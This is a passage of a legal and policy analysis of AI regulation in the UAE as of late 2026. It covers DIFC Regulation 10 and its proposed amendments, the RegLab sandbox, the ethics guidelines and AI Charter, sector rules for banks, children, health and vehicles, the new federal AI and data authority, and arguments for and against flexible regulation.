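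Regulation 10 came into force on 1 September 2023, and its text contains no grace period. The duties on notices, evidence, registers and design have been law since that date, as has the ban on uncertified high-risk use. The ban was complete at first because, according to DIFC's notes, nobody may use a system for such processing until the Commissioner has issued certification requirements.

DIFC published a certification framework in 2024, according to Wilkinson's *Dubai AI Seal Identifying Trusted AI Providers*. In November 2025, Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* named White Label Consultancy as the only external body that DIFC had approved to certify systems. By September 2026, Middle East Privacy was also an accredited certifier, according to Malik. The firm also hires out Autonomous Systems Officers, so a company that uses it for both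 services would have reason to ask how it keeps the two roles separate.

Mayer Brown wrote in January 2026 that certification requirements were still to come that year, which is hard to reconcile with an accredited certifier already operating. Most likely, DIFC had issued the framework but had not yet issued more detailed guidance for companies.

Enforcement began in January 2026. Waystone reported DIFC's plan to start early that year, Malik dates "full enforcement" to January, and Noqta's *DIFC Regulation 10 AI Compliance Dubai 2026* (2026) gives a compliance deadline of 1 January. The regulation itself has no such deadline, so the date is best understood as the Commissioner's decision about when to start penalising companies. It may not protect a company from private claims over earlier conduct, because people have been able to go straight to court since 15 July 2025 and a Deployer that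 breaks Regulation 10 will often have broken the underlying data protection law too. Neither Mayer Brown nor Malik mentions any fine under the rule.

### The 2026 proposals

DIFC proposed changes to Regulation 10 in Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026, which was open for comments from 18 June to 18 July. No enactment had been reported by early December 2026, so the 2023 text apparently still applies. The comparison below relies on Hadef & Partners' summary of the proposed wording.

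| Subject | 2023 text | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standards described in the notice | Codes, certifications or "principles" | Codes, certifications or "policy frameworks" |
| No suitable standard exists | No specific rule | The notice describes the privacy measures built into the system, and the Commissioner may request an impact assessment or convene a review body |
| Devices and robots | No specific rule | Guidance that the notice must be accessible through a common means of interaction, such as a voice assistant |
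| Design principles | Ethical, fair, transparent, secure, accountable | Adds safety, including protection from physical harm |
| Autonomous Systems Officer | Similar skills to a data protection officer | Also needs regulatory, technical and organisational expertise in system governance and certification |
| Companies that need no such officer | No separate duty to assign responsibility | Must make someone internally responsible for compliance |
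| Outside certificates | No express power to recognise them | New Regulation 11 lets the Commissioner recognise accreditation and certification schemes |

Regulation 11 would probably save companies the most work, because a developer that already holds a certificate under a recognised international scheme might not have to start certification again in DIFC. The change to the officer's role could cost companies more, because many would otherwise give the job to their existing data protection officer, who may lack the technical background.

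### The hiring tool in DIFC and ADGM

If the employer that uses AI to score 5,000 applicants were a DIFC company instead of a retailer in Sharjah, it could rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, provided the applicants' interests did not override its own. Article 11 would also allow it to process sensitive data where necessary for employment, which expressly includes recruitment. Consent would be harder to rely on than on the mainland, because DIFC requires it to be freely given.

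Rejected applicants can object to a decision made solely by the tool and require a manual review, subject to exceptions. An employer relying on the contract exception must show that the automated decision was necessary, so a clause in the application form is not enough. Applicants can complain to a functioning regulator, or sue for distress if the employer broke the law.

Regulation 10 makes the employer a Deployer, and the software company an Operator if it runs the tool. The employer needs the notice, the register and evidence of how the tool triggers human intervention when a score may be discriminatory. Malik gives automated hiring as an example of high-risk use. Under the regulation's text, the employer must still check whether the technology is new or different and materially increases the risk to applicants. AI scoring of video interviews probably qualifies, since applicants cannot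 easily tell what affects their scores. If so, the employer may not use the tool until an accredited body has certified it and either the employer or the software company has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer.

If the employer moves to ADGM, it no longer has the duties specific to Regulation 10, including the certificate, the special officer and the AI register. ADGM's law still restricts solely automated rejections and requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing. The employer would also face the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach and a much higher maximum fine.

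### Whether Regulation 10 is an AI law

AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists the rule as enacted (*DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10*, 2023). DIFC had proposed it cautiously. Its *Consultation Paper No. 2* (2023) put "regulating" in quotation marks, called the proposal "a small but important first step", and asked whether data protection principles were a reasonable starting point for controlling systems that were still poorly understood.

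There is a good case for calling DIFC's rule an AI law. Ordinary data protection law does not usually require a certificate for an individual system, or ban a product because it can set its own purposes. DIFC also based its definitions partly on the draft EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

But the rule applies only to systems that process personal data. It doesn't cover an AI agent that trades bonds for a DIFC fund using only market prices, however much money the agent could lose, or a model that searches software for security flaws without handling information about people. The rule's territorial reach is also narrow, so a company elsewhere in Dubai can generally run the hiring tool without a DIFC certificate, unless its processing takes place in the zone.

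Regulation 10 is therefore better described as a data protection rule with binding requirements for AI. The distinction may matter little to a bank or recruiter in DIFC, because most of the AI it uses on customers, staff or applicants involves their data. Any rules on the bond fund's trading agent would have to come from financial regulation.

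## AI policy through guidelines, sandboxes and sector rules, 2017 to 2026

The UAE has no general AI statute that would cover systems like the bond fund's trading agent. Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, written after June 2026, states that no standalone federal law regulated the development, deployment or use of AI at the time. News reports up to early December 2026 don't mention one either.

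In 2017 the UAE became the first country to appoint a minister of state for AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government also launched a national AI strategy running to 2031, which Morgan Lewis says aims to add AED 335 billion (about USD 91 billion) in economic growth.

### How the Regulations Lab works

The federal Regulations Lab (RegLab) is a sandbox, a temporary, supervised arrangement that lets a company test a product before the government has written a law for it. ADGM's financial regulator runs a separate sandbox for financial firms, also called RegLab.

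The federal lab's legal basis is the UAE government's *Federal Decree Law No. (25) of 2018* (2018), which has three articles. It lets the Cabinet grant an interim licence to an innovative project that uses AI or other new technology if no legislation regulates the project. The licence is meant to help the government prepare such legislation. The Cabinet may also temporarily exempt the project from any federal legislation, to the extent the project requires, which an ordinary Cabinet regulation could not do.

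The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (14) of 2019 Organizing the Issuance of Temporary Licenses* (2019) set up the lab within the Cabinet's General Secretariat. The official English text calls it the "Legislation Lab". A licence application goes through four steps:

1. A person or company applies to the lab with evidence that the project is feasible and that the applicant has experience in the field. The application must also include a study of the project's effects, a plan for managing its risks, a work plan and a written promise to follow the licence's terms.
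2. The lab checks these conditions and evaluates the project's likely results and its importance to the country.
3. If the lab supports the project, it sends the Cabinet a recommendation. This covers the timetable, the risks, the views of the government bodies concerned and the federal laws from which the project needs an exemption.
4. If the Cabinet approves, the lab issues the licence.

The licensee must still obey every law that the licence does not expressly set aside. For example, a licence to test delivery robots on public roads could lift a federal rule that every vehicle must have a driver, but the company would remain fully liable if a robot injured a pedestrian. The lab can require financial or other guarantees in advance, depending on the risk. The exemption power covers only federal legislation, so any emirate rules on road use would still apply.

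The resolution sets no maximum term. The lab decides how long each licence lasts and when it can end early, and the licensee stays responsible to third parties after it ends. Neither text gives the company a right to continue if the licence expires before the permanent law is ready, so the company could have to stop even after a successful test.

It is also unclear how many AI products qualify for the sandbox. The PDPL already covers automated decisions about people, so the lab could reject a hiring tool because legislation exists. The developer would answer that no law regulates AI recruitment as an activity. The sandbox is easier to use for a physical product that existing law plainly did not anticipate.

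Self-driving cars are the best-known example. In July 2023 the Cabinet gave WeRide, a Chinese company, the first national licence to test self-driving vehicles on the country's roads. The licence appears to have been issued under the 2018 decree-law, since the Cabinet was approving a technology that federal traffic law did not yet cover. WeRide and Uber opened a commercial robotaxi service in Abu Dhabi in December 2024, at first with safety operators on board, and began driverless commercial trips there in November 2025.

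During the same period, in June 2024, the Cabinet approved a federal traffic law that, according to Dubai Media Office, takes account of the growing use of self-driving vehicles. RegLab's designers intended this sequence, although the government would probably have updated its traffic law without WeRide.

### The ethics guidelines and the AI Charter

Dubai published AI ethics principles and guidelines in January 2019, and the federal AI minister's office published a national guide, *AI Ethics: Principles and Guidelines*, in December 2022. Under the Dubai guidelines, organisations should make their AI systems fair, accountable, transparent and explainable, and the people who design, develop and deploy a system should be accountable for it. The guidelines come with a self-assessment tool for organisations. The national guide contains similar principles and adds others, such as safety, privacy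 and environmental sustainability.

The Cabinet approved the AI Charter in June 2024. Its 12 principles include safety, avoiding algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability. Under the last principle, the UAE commits to following existing treaties and laws. The Charter has no penalties or complaints procedure. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE prime minister and ruler of Dubai, overstated its legal effect when he said, in remarks reported by Dubai Media Office, that it "ensures compliance with the highest standards of safety and privacy".

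If the Sharjah retailer that scores job applicants never tests its tool for bias, it ignores both the guidelines and the Charter but faces no fine under either. As with other guidelines, any consequences would have to come from elsewhere, such as a government customer's contract that includes the principles or a court's view of good practice. An applicant cannot sue simply because the retailer ignored the Charter.

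### Rules for banks, children, hospitals and vehicles

Banks have more reason to follow guidance, because the Central Bank licenses and inspects them. Its 2026 text on AI in banking appears to be guidance rather than a regulation, so departing from it is probably not a violation in itself. But a bank that ignores it may still break binding rules on risk management or consumer protection. For example, if a bank cannot explain why its model refused a loan, the Central Bank could treat that as poor model management.

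A new banking law, Federal Decree-Law No. 6 of 2025, took effect on 16 September 2025. According to Afridi & Angell's *The UAE's new banking law*, it extended the Central Bank's remit for the first time to technology companies that support financial services. A company that provides a credit-scoring model to mainland banks should therefore check whether it needs its own licence.

The bond fund in DIFC is under the DFSA's supervision instead. The DFSA requires the firms it regulates to have adequate systems and controls, and this applies to a trading agent as it does to any other software.

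Federal Decree-Law No. 26 of 2025 on child digital safety is clearly binding. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and gave companies a year to comply. It covers digital platforms, including apps, that operate in the UAE or target users there, so it probably applies to companies that offer chatbot apps to the public. A platform generally needs a parent's explicit and verifiable consent to process the personal data of a child under 13, and may not use that data for targeted advertising. This partly fills a gap in the PDPL, which sets no age of consent.

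In 2026 the Cabinet issued Resolution No. 106, which regulates children's access to social media. Al Bayan reported that it sets a minimum age of 15 and requires platforms to check ages effectively, protect personal data and limit commercial targeting of children. For users aged 15 to 16, platforms must restrict content, disable high-risk features and regulate time spent online. These duties affect the algorithms that recommend posts and choose advertisements, even though the resolution is not an AI law. Platforms have 12 months to comply, according to Gulf News, which also covered the Interior Ministry's campaign on the new rules in *Think before you share* (Ata, 2026).

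In health care, the binding rules on AI come mostly from the emirates. Abu Dhabi's Department of Health published a policy on AI in 2018, and the Dubai Health Authority has one too. The International Bar Association's *How is AI in healthcare being regulated in the UAE?* concludes that both "effectively function as binding regulations" despite being called policies. This makes sense because the same authorities license hospitals and clinics, so a hospital that ignores their policy risks its licence. A software developer without a health licence would mostly be affected through its contracts with hospitals.

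A federal health AI law may replace this arrangement. In May 2026 the Cabinet approved "the drafting of a Federal Law" on smart health applications and AI in the health sector, according to Dubai Media Office. Aletihad (2026) adds that the law would create a single framework for matters including the development, licensing and accreditation of such systems. The Cabinet approved only the drafting, although GovCon Exec's *UAE Establishes Federal AI & Data Authority* describes the law as "greenlit", which could suggest that it has passed.

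Self-driving vehicles have the most specific rules. The federal traffic law, Federal Decree-Law No. 14 of 2024, took effect in March 2025. Dubai had already passed Law No. 9 of 2023, which requires companies to get a licence from the emirate's transport authority to operate a self-driving vehicle. The operator must compensate people for damage the vehicle causes, so an injured passenger does not have to work out whether the software developer, the carmaker or the operator was at fault. The operator can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

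### The federal AI and data authority

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which reports to the Cabinet. It takes over the work of the federal AI Office, the Data Office and the digital government sector of the telecommunications regulator. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, chairs it.

The authority will lead the national AI strategy, manage government data, set standards and propose legislation, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. Ata (2026), in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*, calls the last role "developing legislation", but the official wording does not give the authority power to pass rules itself. A new AI statute would still have to go through the process for federal laws or decree-laws.

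The authority's power over private companies is also uncertain. Its official list of functions refers to compliance by federal bodies and does not mention fining companies or investigating complaints from the public. The Data Office could investigate complaints, and Al Bayan reported that the office's responsibilities and resources would move to the new authority. Al Tamimi & Company therefore considers it an open question whether the authority will have rulemaking, supervisory or enforcement powers.

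A founding law should settle this, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026. One is probably needed, because a decree-law created the Data Office and the Cabinet therefore cannot abolish it or transfer its statutory powers by announcement alone. Until a statute does so, the Data Office presumably remains the regulator under the PDPL.

The authority's early work is hard to identify. In August 2026 the government released a guide to designing public services that use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions with little human involvement, but Al Bayan attributed the guide to a separate body, the national committee on agentic AI. A new Ministerial Council for AI and Development also works in this area.

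### The government's case for flexible rules

Al Olama set out the government's position in an October 2026 interview with CNBC, which Al Bayan reported in Arabic. He described the country's attitude as "cautious optimism" and said it would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop. He thought that obstructing innovation was entirely the wrong approach and that people greatly exaggerated what AI systems can do. In his view, the UAE's existing rules are proactive without being restrictive, keep the technology under control, and hold companies accountable where necessary.

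He also objected to AI companies calling themselves "labs". He argued that the word suggests non-profit institutions working for the public good, when the companies are businesses seeking revenue. He therefore thought the debate should be about making them accountable rather than whether the technology is dangerous.

A few days later he applied a similar standard to AI itself, saying that it must earn trust through risk-based oversight and accountability before it gets broader decision-making powers (Ibrahim, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*).

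The main argument for flexibility is that technology changes faster than legislation. A detailed statute written in 2021 would have contained little that applies to today's AI agents, and a ministry can revise a guideline without going through the legislative process. RegLab also lets officials watch a product in use before they decide what the law should require.

The government is also trying to speed up legislation. According to Dubai Media Office, the Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office in 2025, which is to use AI to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. If this works, it will weaken the case for relying on guidelines, because the Cabinet could update statutes more quickly too. But faster drafting may not be enough, because the PDPL's regulations have been missing for years and it seems unlikely that the Cabinet just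 needed more time to write them.

### Objections to the flexible approach

Critics can point out that guidelines do little for a person harmed by an AI system. Nidal Al Tunaiji, a columnist in Al Bayan, asked in October 2026 who reviews an algorithm's decision and who is responsible if it is wrong. Al Tunaiji supports flexible legislation but wants it to divide responsibility clearly between developers, operators and users of AI systems.

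Arguably, the courts can already handle such cases. Al Tamimi & Company lists the civil code, the penal code, the cybercrime law and data protection law among the rules that apply to AI. The new civil code of early 2026 gives judges more discretion when no legislation covers a case, according to the state news agency's account in Al Bayan. They can turn to the principles of Islamic sharia and choose the solution that best serves justice and the circumstances. A judge therefore does not have to dismiss a claim merely because no AI statute exists.

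This helps most when the harm is obvious and the claimant knows who caused it. It helps less for the rejected job applicant, who would struggle to prove harm. Dubai's self-driving vehicle law shows that a short rule about who must pay can solve much of the problem without a general AI statute. Al Olama's argument that AI companies should be accountable supports passing more such rules.

A second objection concerns the state, which the PDPL mostly exempts. In 2026 the federal government set a target of moving half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. According to Dubai Media Office, Sheikh Mohammed said the technology would be used for "autonomous execution and decision-making" and that the government would judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it. The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create faster and smarter government* (2026)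 reported that the first agents would work in areas including tax auditing and procurement. Officials judged on speed have a reason to play down an agent's mistakes.

If an AI agent wrongly flags a shop for underpaying tax, the owner can challenge the resulting assessment through the ordinary tax appeals process, which ends in court. But the owner cannot use the PDPL to find out what personal data the agent used or to demand that a human review its decision.

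The government can answer that it supervises its own agents. The plan calls for a phased rollout with continuous assessment of performance and impact, and the new authority is supposed to make federal bodies follow its standards. These safeguards are useful, especially if the authority is willing to stop a ministry from using a faulty agent, but they are internal controls that the shop owner has no evident way to enforce. A right to an explanation and a human review would address the objection directly, and the government could grant it without slowing most routine uses of AI.

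The new authority also has two roles that may conflict. It must increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP, and it inherits the office meant to protect personal data. A strict rule on training data could help protect personal data but make the GDP goal harder to meet, and the same minister would be responsible for both. Ksenia Andreeva, a lawyer at Morgan Lewis in Dubai, raises a related concern that AI and digital government could crowd out data protection in the authority's early work.

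Andreeva is nevertheless fairly optimistic. She argues that splitting responsibility between several bodies had left it unclear who would enforce the law, and that the conditions for progress are in place for the first time. She also suggests that the authority learn from the data protection commissioners in DIFC and ADGM, who already issue decisions and impose sanctions.

Saudi Arabia offers some support for this view. Its data and AI authority both promotes AI and oversees data protection, and it issued the regulations for the kingdom's data protection law in 2023, so combining the roles does not have to prevent enforcement. Keeping them separate did not help much in the UAE, where the Data Office issued no regulations and no known fines. The conflict of interest will matter more once the authority has to decide a case against a large AI company, particularly a state-owned one.
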